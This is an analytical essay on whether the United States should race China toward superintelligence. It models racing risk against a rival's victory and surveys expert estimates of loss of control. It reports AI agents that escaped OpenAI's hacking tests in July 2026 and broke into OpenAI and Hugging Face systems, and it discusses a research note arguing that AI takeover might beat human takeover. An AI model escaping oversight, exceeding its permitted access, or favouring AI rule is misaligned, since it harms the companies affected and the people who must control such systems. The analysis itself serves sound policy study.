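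Altman has an obvious interest in this argument. OpenAI's 2026 principles contrast a future in which a "small handful of companies" control superintelligence with one in which people hold power in a decentralised way, and OpenAI would be one of the handful. The company has since set up a team to study how a free society can protect individual rights as AI advances. *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post in which Ball gives his own views and not the company's, opens with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" are enough to hold back power. Madison thought they were not. Written limits last only if other parts of the government can and will enforce them, so it matters how well American institutions are enforcing them now.

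### How strong American checks are

The most alarming measurements come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections, civil liberties, the rule of law, and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the executive. V-Dem asks country experts, typically five or more for each item, to score these features separately, then combines their scores.

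The American score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, which put the United States 51st out of 179 countries. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 figure, so the fall is much larger than the stated uncertainty. It is the largest one-year fall for the United States since 1789. Of more than 25,000 yearly scores for all countries since then, only 36 show a larger fall. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion.

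In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, David Altman and colleagues (2026) use these data to argue that, for the first time in over 50 years, the United States is not a liberal democracy. By their account, Congress's power to restrain the president declined most, falling by a third in one year to its lowest level in over a century. This is a problem for Amodei's proposals, several of which rely on Congress to pass limits and then make sure the government follows them.

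Elections are the main exception. V-Dem scores items such as electoral fraud only in election years, so the 2025 figures for those items still describe the 2024 vote. According to V-Dem, the report's editor, Staffan Lindberg, called the 2026 midterm elections "a critical test" and said that the country would fall further if the election scores dropped too.

Other organisations also found a decline, but a much smaller one. Pew Research Center put three ratings side by side:

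| Rating | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem liberal democracy index | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | 4% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 0 to 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 3% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the three ratings measure different things and V-Dem's gives a lot of weight to checks on the executive. But a reader who saw only the other two would think American democracy had declined slightly.

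In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng made a more general criticism of ratings that rely on experts' judgment. They argued that experts might have become more pessimistic and that democracy might not have weakened as much as their scores implied, because more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little decline worldwide. Asking five experts instead of one does not solve this if all five follow the same news. But Little and Meng wrote before the American score fell in 2025, and experts' mood would have to change very suddenly to explain a drop that large in one year.

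Even within V-Dem, the tone differs. Nord and colleagues write that American democracy is being dismantled at a speed without precedent in modern history, though their report carries a disclaimer that its views are not the project's official position. The project's steering committee gives the same numbers but stresses their uncertainty. All three ratings indicate that the checks weakened in 2025, but they differ on how much. None of them measures whether those checks could stop a president who had an obedient machine army.

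### What this means for policy toward China

If any small group with a decisive advantage is dangerous, it makes little sense for the United States to race for one or to trust Beijing with one. People can hold this view without thinking well of the CCP. The aim is to keep anyone from getting a decisive advantage, starting at home, where Americans can pass laws. Altman also starts at home, and wants the government's help with international coordination only after companies have done what they can themselves, Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman concerned about artificial intelligence taking control over humans* reports. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Shares 2 Ways AI Progress Could Go Very*.

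On this view, export controls on chips are useful if they stop the CCP from getting ahead, but harmful if they help a few American executives and officials get so far ahead that no one can restrain them. A person who fears concentrated power would therefore want limits on how the American government and companies use AI to be in place by the time the controls take effect.

Amodei has two objections to relying on a balance of power. The balance may not last, because, as he argued in 2025, a temporary lead in AI could become a lasting one. If the balance did last, the world might split into blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government using AI to repress its own people and none able to overthrow another. The first objection is serious for anyone who hopes that countries can hold each other in check. The second shows that a balance between countries does not protect the people inside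 them, but an American lead does not protect Americans from their own government either. The second objection is therefore a strong argument for limiting each government's power at home, whichever country is ahead.

Amodei also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and would treat some large-scale surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. The CCP is unlikely to accept a rule against methods it uses to govern. But the United States could hardly ask other countries to support the taboo while leaving itself free to do the same things.

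### What other countries can claim

Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China. If either country gained a decisive advantage, it could make decisions for all of them, even though they cannot vote for its government. For people in Brazil or Indonesia, an American monopoly on superintelligence would also be rule by foreigners, even if it were milder than a Chinese one.

Amodei's June essay offers these countries a place in a coalition led by democracies, similar to the entente he proposed in 2024. Members would share chips, defend one another and spread the economic benefits of AI, while keeping full authority over their own affairs. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States. The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards.

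This would give members a good deal of protection and a share of the wealth, but little control. Amodei wants them to coordinate their safety standards but does not propose giving them a vote on whether an American company may train a more powerful model. It is also unclear who would hold the United States to the coalition's rules, since the other members would depend on it for AI. This is a real concern if Nord and colleagues are right about American democracy. MIRI's treaty has a similar gap, because only the United States and China would sit on its executive council at first.

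A coalition of democracies would also exclude most of the world's people at first. Nord and colleagues estimate that 74 percent of the world's population live in autocracies, among which they count India, Indonesia and Pakistan. A looser definition of democracy would admit India and greatly lower this figure, and someone would have to choose the definition.

Giving other countries a larger share in decisions could mean letting them vote on when to train more capable systems, placing inspectors from several countries inside the leading companies, or giving other countries copies of the best models. Davidson and colleagues advise sharing systems with several independent parties, and sharing copies between countries would extend that advice to governments. It would also give thieves more places to steal from, a risk that is smaller if other countries get a say in decisions but not the models.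 A repressive government's vote, however, would not represent the people it represses.

### Whether imperfect checks are good enough

People who think it matters most which state leads reply that China has almost no checks on power, even if American ones are weak. Nord and colleagues place China among the least democratic countries, alongside North Korea and Myanmar. The United States, even after its decline, has contested elections, independent groups that can organise against the government, and courts that sometimes rule against it. Amodei can publish proposals to restrict his own government's use of AI, and he observes that the Chinese people have no voice in what their government does.

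This reply is right about the present, and it refutes the claim that the two governments are equally dangerous. But concentrated power can be dangerous in any government's hands and still be more dangerous in some than in others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a decisive advantage would end in lasting dictatorship 60 percent of the time if the CCP held it and 20 percent of the time if an American government did. It would then matter very much who got it, but a 20 percent chance of permanent tyranny would still be far too high, and domestic limits that halved it would be well worth having.

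The difference between the two figures may also shrink if AI replaces the American soldiers, prosecutors and civil servants who can now refuse an order or leak it. So the American advantage is most reliable now, which is also when Congress and the courts are best placed to impose limits that would preserve it.

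## How bad a rival's victory must be to justify a race

An American government might misuse superintelligence less than the CCP would, but racing to make sure that America leads could still be a mistake if it made loss of control much more likely. To compare these risks, we can assign a value of 1 to one's own state leading with its AI under control, and 0 to loss of control. The rival leading with its AI under control is then worth some number *v*. If *v* is 0.9, the rival's victory is almost as good as one's own. If *v* is 0, it is as bad as loss of control, and if *v* is negative, it is worse.

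Suppose again that a decisive advantage would lead to lasting dictatorship 60 percent of the time if the CCP held it and 20 percent of the time if an American government did. If dictatorship were as bad as losing control, and every other outcome were equally good, a Chinese victory would turn out well 40 percent of the time and an American one 80 percent, so *v* would be 0.5. The value of 1 for an American victory is only the unit of measurement and doesn't assume that such a victory would be ideal.

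### A model of the choice

Let *r* be the risk that whoever leads loses control, and *w* the chance that one's own state leads. A policy is then worth, on average,

(1 − *r*)(*w* + (1 − *w*)*v*).

The first bracket is the chance that somebody keeps control, and the second is how good the result is on average if somebody does.

All the numbers below are invented. Suppose a joint slowdown has a 10 percent risk of losing control and gives each state an even chance of leading. The slowdown is then worth 0.45 + 0.45*v*. Racing raises a state's chance of leading to 80 percent but also increases the risk of losing control. The table shows three possible levels of that increased risk.

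| Policy | Own state leads safely | Rival leads safely | Loss of control | Racing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint slowdown | 45% | 45% | 10% | |
| Race with 12% risk | 70% | 18% | 12% | *v* is below 0.93 |
| Race with 30% risk | 56% | 14% | 30% | *v* is below 0.35 |
| Race with 60% risk | 32% | 8% | 60% | *v* is below −0.35 |

If a race carries a 12 percent risk of loss of control, it adds only two percentage points of danger and makes a safe victory for one's own state much more likely, so almost anybody who prefers that victory should race. If the risk is 30 percent, the race makes a safe rival victory 31 points less likely, but it makes a safe victory for one's own state only 11 points more likely and loss of control 20 points more likely. Racing is then worthwhile only if *v* is below 11/31, or about 0.35.

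In this example, racing gives one a lower chance of a safe victory than the slowdown does once the risk of losing control in a race passes about 44 percent. At 60 percent, racing's only benefit is that the rival is less likely to win, and it achieves this mostly by raising the chance that nobody does. Only someone who thinks the rival's rule would be worse than losing control could prefer to race at that risk.

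The same arithmetic gives the highest risk a person should accept for a given *v*. The limit is 13 percent if *v* is 0.9 and 25 percent if *v* is 0.5. Taken literally, Bessent's remark that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won implies a *v* of about 0. Even then, he should refuse to race if the risk is above 44 percent. MIRI thinks the risk is close to 100 percent, which would make the race worth nothing, and the slowdown would be better unless *v* were below −1.

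People argue mostly about *r* and *v*, but the answer is just as sensitive to *w*. If the rival responds by racing harder, a race might raise a country's chance of leading only to 60 percent. At a risk of 30 percent, the threshold for *v* would then fall from 0.35 to −0.18. If instead a joint slowdown preserved the present American lead, leaving the United States with a 70 percent chance of leading, the threshold would fall to −0.54. Supporters of racing therefore have to show both that a race would change who leads and that it matters who leads.

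### Careless rivals and broken agreements

Using a single *r* assumes that the two states are equally likely to lose control, but Amodei and others expect American companies to be more careful. Suppose the risk of losing control in a race is 25 percent if one's own state leads and 50 percent if the rival does. With an 80 percent chance of leading, the overall risk is still 30 percent, but the race is now worth 0.6 + 0.1*v*, and the threshold rises from 0.35 to 0.43.

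That is a small change, because greater care at home helps the case for racing mainly by lowering the overall risk. If one's own state could race with a risk of only 12 percent while the rival's risk remained 50 percent, the threshold would be 0.73. Supporters of racing therefore need American companies to be careful while they race, even if China would be reckless.

A state's rival might also cheat on a slowdown. Suppose cheating would cut the state's chance of leading to 20 percent and raise the risk of losing control to 30 percent, the same as in an open race. A 25 percent chance of cheating then raises the threshold for racing from 0.35 to 0.56, and a 50 percent chance raises it to 0.73. If cheating is certain, the threshold reaches 1, so the state should race against any rival whose victory it likes less than its own.

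The objection that China would not keep its word is strong for people who think a race would be moderately risky, but much weaker for those who think it would probably end in disaster. If an open race and a broken agreement both carried a 60 percent risk, a 50 percent chance of cheating would raise the threshold only from −0.35 to 0.18.

Inspections help even if they miss some violations. Suppose again that racing carries a 30 percent risk and that there is a 50 percent chance of cheating, but that inspectors catch four out of five cheats early enough for one's own state to resume the race with no time lost. The threshold is then 0.49 instead of 0.73. The assumption of no lost time overstates the benefit of inspections, since a state that has paused would probably lose some.

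The prospect of getting caught can also discourage cheating. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams choose in each of many rounds whether to follow safety precautions. A disaster becomes more likely the more often the winner has ignored them. A team that ignores them also risks being caught, in which case nobody adopts its products and it earns nothing. This is a plausible penalty for a company, but it would work less well on a government that wanted superintelligence for its army, because an army does not need customers.

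### Racing to the Precipice

So far we have assumed a number for the risk of a race. In practice the risk depends on how careful the developers choose to be, which depends on how much they mind losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*, a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Most later work on AI races draws on their model.

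Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If *μ* is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a team then probably gives up a smaller share of its score to reach a given level of safety.

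A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". In the notation used above, *e* is 1 − *v*. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't care who wins, and teams with an enmity of 1 find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices at which no team would do better by changing only its own. The simplest case has *n* teams that don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the cost balance when

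*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or when *s* is 1, if the formula gives more than that. More enmity and more teams both lower the safety level, and a larger *μ* raises it.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 2, an arbitrary value, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
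|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always makes the outcome safer in the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects. In the earlier calculation, a low *v* was a reason to accept more risk. In this model it also creates risk, because each side cuts precautions to stop the other from winning. A government therefore makes the race more dangerous for both sides if it convinces its own engineers, and its rival's, that defeat would be a catastrophe.

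Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little if a rival is close behind. A team that doesn't know whether anyone is close has less reason to take risks. But when both enmity and *μ* are low, making every capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

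By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, where two firms choose how fast to advance. The results probably differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. When two developers slow down together over months or years, each needs to see that the other has not sped up. If inspectors could confirm that both sides were keeping an agreement without revealing how capable either side's systems were, they would avoid both problems, but it may be hard to check compliance without learning about capabilities.

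Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. One exception is when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is fairly high. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Rendall and colleagues note that a 2020 survey counted 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes have no chance of leading today, but if any of them could, the least cautious might decide the outcome for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to merge, which would also leave power in fewer hands.

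### Models in which developers can pause

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines Amodei's call for pacing using a model in which two firms can choose any speed at any moment, from a full stop to an all-out race. If the hazard is low, the firms race and cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. At intermediate hazards, both racing and pacing are stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research, a greater hazard and more patience all favour pacing. But even very fast safety progress does not eliminate the racing equilibrium, so two firms with good reasons to slow down could still get stuck in a race.

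*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents the two-country model behind Sinha's "Subversion" case. The model assumes that a pause removes all risk and that racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. I converted its formulas to the scale used here. When the countries are level, the winner takes everything and the outcome is fairly predictable, a country will join a pause if its *v* is above about 0.61, but will pause while its rival races only if its *v* is above 0.90. Between these values, each country wants to do what the other does.

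A country with a 90 percent chance of winning would pause even if its rival kept racing, provided its *v* were above about 0.49. The country behind would join the pause only if its own *v* were above 0.79. The follower's *v* depends on how it views the leader's victory. If the United States is ahead, it could therefore help get China to stop by making an American victory less frightening to Beijing, but not by telling American voters how bad a Chinese victory would be.

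### What the models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* doesn't allow a negative *v* either. But in the calculation above, someone would favour a race with a 60 percent risk only if they believed a rival's victory was worse than a disaster.

Most of these models also leave out the war that Katzke and Futerman fear. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told an interviewer, Andy Fitch, that ruling out war between great powers might remove a tenth of all risk to humanity's survival over the coming century. If racing makes war more likely, it does more harm than *r* implies.

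*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists several of its own simplifications. The two countries decide only once and can only race or pause, although a government could keep building while spending more on safety. Each country acts as a single person, whereas an American president has to think about elections every four years. The race also ends when one country wins, but in reality the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence and lose control of it, so a careful winner would make everyone safe only if it could stop or persuade the others.

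The calculation also leaves out people in other countries. For someone in Brazil, an American victory may be only slightly better than a Chinese one, while loss of control would be just as deadly as for an American. That person would put *v* close to 1 and accept very little extra risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats the harm that a racing developer imposes on others as a separate part of the problem, alongside impatience and the appeal of the prize.

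A slowdown also has political dangers. In an excerpt on Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan warns that turning to world government to deal with global catastrophes could make totalitarian rule more likely, which he considers the greater threat. If the institutions behind a joint slowdown had a 5 percent chance of becoming a world tyranny no better than losing control, the threshold for a race with a 30 percent risk would rise from 0.35 to 0.46. MIRI's treaty is far from a world government, but a government could keep its new monitoring powers after the danger had passed.

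### Permanent tyranny and extinction

No model can determine what *v* is. Philosophers who study the worst things that could happen to humanity have mostly put permanent tyranny in the same class as extinction. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced that class, which covers anything that would permanently destroy humanity's potential for a good future, including a global dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

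In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people could never recover, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but in a terrible form "with little or no value". In his interview with Fitch, he calls the dystopia "a world in chains". Taken at face value, "little or no value" puts *v* near 0 if the rival's victory leads to such a world.

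But the class is broad, including futures that lose nine tenths of their potential value as well as futures that lose all of it. A tyranny belongs in it only if it can never end, so someone who cites Ord to support a race with China has to show that a Chinese victory would probably produce a permanent tyranny. If the chance of that were 20 percent, and a Chinese victory were otherwise worth 0.9, *v* would be 0.72. In the example above, a race would then make sense only if its risk were below about 18 percent.

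Life under a dictatorship is usually worth living. Most people who lived in the Soviet Union or Mao's China did not wish they had never been born. They had families, friends and work they cared about, which is a good reason to think that *v* is above 0 even for a harsh regime. But this argument is about the average person, and applies much less to prisoners or persecuted minorities. It also relies on past dictatorships, which needed healthy workers and soldiers. A regime run by machines might not need its people at all, and could treat them well or badly as it liked.

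### The chance of later reform

People can recover from a tyranny but not from extinction. Ord says that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. Suppose a tyranny had a 1 percent chance of ending in each century. It would last 10,000 years on average, which is a very long time for people to suffer but only 1 percent of a million years. Judged over the whole future, *v* would be about 0.99 even if life under the regime had no value.

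For anyone who thinks mainly about the very long term, *v* depends almost entirely on whether the regime could last forever. If there is a 30 percent chance that it could, and life under it is worth nothing, *v* is about 0.7. People who care most about the next few generations get a different answer, because even a tyranny that lasted only 200 years would outlast their grandchildren.

The history of totalitarian regimes doesn't settle how likely a permanent one is. The economist Bryan Caplan points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao, and that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. He asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky (Econlib 2005, extracts from *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan 2008).

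Caplan's answer depends on succession. A totalitarian regime survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. When free countries also exist, the regime must either let future leaders learn from abroad, where they may lose their faith, or close itself off and fall behind. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no other countries to learn from or fall behind. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that such a government would appear within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He called this a guess, and he made it long before today's AI.

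80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that AI systems do not die, so superintelligence might remove the problem of succession. A party could have the same system enforce its doctrine for millennia. But Caplan's argument also applies differently to two things that people often mean by a Chinese victory. If China merely had the best AI and more influence, free countries would still exist and its future leaders would still be exposed to them. If it used a decisive advantage to rule everyone, there would be no free countries to influence its leaders. So *v* should be far higher in the first case than in the second.

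People who cite permanent tyranny as a reason to act have studied it surprisingly little, as a contributor to the forum debate *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* complained. Any confident value for *v*, high or low, is therefore hard to defend.

### Futures worse than extinction

*v* could also be negative if some futures contain so much suffering that it would be better for nobody to exist. Annabaa (2020) quotes a 2017 report by the Global Priorities Project, which warned that a long future under an especially brutal world state could "arguably be worse than complete extinction". 80,000 Hours suggests that if AI systems can suffer, a state might create enormous numbers of them and use them for its own goals without protecting them.

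A small chance of something like this can outweigh a large chance of ordinary repression. If a rival's rule had a 95 percent chance of being worth 0.6 and a 5 percent chance of being worth −10, *v* would be only 0.07. But one could justify almost any policy by assuming a bad enough worst case. The same worst case also has to be considered for the other outcomes, since an American government, a company or a misaligned AI could mistreat digital minds just as a Chinese government could. An extreme possibility lowers *v* only if it is more likely under the rival than under the alternatives.

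### Human takeover and AI takeover

The comparison with extinction assumes that losing control would kill everyone, as MIRI expects. AI might instead take over and leave people alive, which would make the bottom of the scale less bad. A regime under which life is worth living could then have a negative *v* if AI rule were better.

Suppose extinction is worth 0, one's own state's victory 1, the rival's rule 0.2 and an AI takeover 0.3. On a scale where the AI takeover is 0 and one's own state's victory is 1, *v* is (0.2 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about −0.14. If losing control meant extinction, *v* would be 0.2. The highest risk at which racing makes sense in the example is 36 percent if losing control means extinction and 50 percent if it means an AI takeover. Thinking better of AI rule therefore makes a race look more attractive, as long as one still thinks the rival's rule is worse.

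Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the view that a person who used AI to take over the world would be worse than an AI that took over itself. He calls the piece a rough research note and is not very confident in this view. He starts from the claim that today's models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. He thinks this is because developers reward models for appearing nice and helpful, whereas evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in humans.

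Most people would never try to take over the world, and neither would most AI systems, so the fair comparison is between a person and an AI that did. Davidson accepts that this makes the AI look much worse, since a takeover would suggest that alignment had failed. We also know less about what an AI might want than about what people want, so its goals could be very strange. He replies that alignment might fail only in part. Developers might give an AI good values but fail to make it accept human control.

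Davidson expects the people most likely to seize the world to be more self-obsessed and ruthless than most people. Some might be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely for an AI. But a dictator who has won completely has less to gain from cruelty, and might behave better once he feels safe. Davidson also puts a lot of weight on competence. He thinks human rulers would be more likely than an AI to make a huge, irreversible mistake, though they could avoid this by taking advice from AI.

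The weakest part of Davidson's argument is the part about how nice today's models are. He notes that future systems will probably spend much more of their training on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, and that such systems might fill the future with things people don't value. He also wrote before the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* said that people who had considered the question earlier, including at the Center on Long-Term Risk, mostly concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

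Even if Davidson is right, his argument applies to American leaders as much as to the CCP. If a race makes a takeover by an American leader more likely, an American victory is worth less too, so the case for racing does not clearly improve.

### How ethical theories set *v*

People who agree about all the facts can still disagree about *v*, because ethical theories differ on what makes a future good. Even whether a world counts as a dystopia may depend on one's moral theory, according to an Effective Altruism Forum entry (Pablo, 2023).

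Total utilitarianism adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. If a rival's regime let humanity grow as much as a free society would, but people were half as well off, *v* would be 0.5. But if a free society would spread to other stars, and the regime kept everyone on Earth for fear of losing control of them, the free future might contain a thousand times as much wellbeing, and *v* would be 0.001. In that case, the regime would be almost as bad as extinction even if people under it were fairly happy, because so many others would never exist.

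Some philosophers hold that we should care about making people happy but have no reason to create more happy people. One version of this view counts only people who are alive now or who will exist whatever we decide. Extinction would be terrible on this view because it would kill about eight billion people. A tyranny that left them alive with lives 30 percent worse would have a *v* of 0.7. Someone who accepts this should usually be much more reluctant to race than a total utilitarian who expects the regime to stop humanity from growing.

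Under a theory that gives most weight to preventing suffering, *v* can be far below 0, since extinction ends all suffering and a cruel regime might multiply it. A value that low seems to be a strong reason to race, but the scale works only if one's own victory ranks above loss of control. In the strict form of the theory it doesn't, because any future with people in it contains some suffering and is therefore worse than an empty one.

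People also disagree about how much freedom matters. Ord divides dystopias by whether the people living in them want them: nobody does, some do and force them on the rest, or most or all do. A regime with superintelligence might move a society from one group to another by shaping what its citizens believe from childhood. If a good life consists of feeling happy or getting what one wants, such a society could have a *v* close to 1. Someone who thinks people need to be able to form their own opinions and choose their rulers would put it much lower, even if the citizens were content.

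Finally, some people object to governments deciding by adding up values, because they think it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent, even if the result is better on average. On that view, the United States could not justify a race with a 30 percent risk by showing that *v* was 0.2, because most of the people it would endanger have no say in the decision. The same objection applies, with less force, to a joint slowdown that leaves a 10 percent risk, unless those people have consented to it or every alternative would put them in greater danger.

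## How likely loss of control is, and whether it depends on the country

People who say that loss of control threatens both nations alike may mean that everyone would suffer the harm, or that it is equally likely whoever builds the AI. The first can be true even if the second is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American laboratory would lose control of a superintelligence 10 percent of the time and a Chinese one 30 percent of the time. Either failure would harm both Americans and Chinese, but both would be safer if the American laboratory built it first, so even a Chinese citizen who feared only loss of control would have to hope for that outcome.

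A complete loss of control would almost certainly harm everyone, since an AI that could take over the internet would have no reason to stay within one country. Smaller failures can be more local. The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, both American companies. A foreign government could easily see early failures like this as its rival's problem.

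The probability of losing control of a superintelligence is much the same whoever builds it if MIRI is right that present methods cannot align one, or if alignment is so easy that even a careless laboratory will probably succeed. Care makes the most difference somewhere between these extremes. If the risk were 95 percent even with the best available precautions, a reckless laboratory could add no more than five points to it, but it could make a 10 percent risk several times higher.

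### What experts expect

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from December 2024, is the latest round of AI Impacts' survey, the longest-running survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

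Respondents to one question gave a median probability of 10 percent, and an average of 18.3 percent, that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across three versions of the question combined, 51 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

A year earlier the median was 5 percent and the average 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median then doubled while the average rose only slightly, probably because people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the middle answer from 5 to 10 percent.

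Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions assumed the point of view of people who expect disaster. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that AI Impacts randomly assigns people different versions of the question, and that every version had a median of 5 or 10 percent in 2023. This is a good check on the wording, but it cannot show how people like Dietterich would have answered. If sceptics refuse more often than others, the results are too high. The survey probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Some of those researchers are very worried, so this could make the results too low.

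Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Their answers to two such similar questions were 56 years apart, so they probably don't have a precise figure in mind for the likelihood of extinction either.

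The question also covers more than loss of control. It would include terrorists using an obedient AI to design a virus that killed everybody, and it might include a permanent dictatorship run with AI.

Two other recent surveys have the same limitation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025, over three rounds. Experts could revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous responses. They thought the worst risk was AI with "dangerous capabilities", such as deception, hacking and copying itself, whether the harm came from misuse, misalignment or an accident. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts to estimate the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years.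 They gave separate estimates for slow and rapid progress in AI up to 2030.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10% |
| AI experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Average 21.5% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2030 | Median 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
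| AI experts, May–June 2026 | The same | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Most of the wide gap between the two expert panels' forecasts for 2030 comes from the size of the disaster they were asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Its median expert gave this a 62 percent chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did happen, a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15 percent, not far from the other panel's 21.5 percent. So the experts tend to think serious accidents or attacks are much more likely this decade than something on the scale of extinction.

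Some people at AI companies give far higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was more than a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50 percent without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

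Company researchers see models that outsiders don't, so their views deserve attention. But these people chose to speak, several of them in the week when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction. Their less worried colleagues had less reason to speak. This kind of selection can greatly affect the average estimate of risk. At a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 percent before anyone had spoken, about three times the average among researchers in 2023.

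The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. It said that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. It judged that AI systems at the time could not cause it but were getting better at relevant skills, such as working without supervision.

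None of these surveys had separate questions about AI built in China and AI built in the United States, so they help estimate the overall risk but not how it differs between the two countries.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave each of tens of thousands of AI agents a program to break into through a particular flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, to find out what the models could do, the company ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have.

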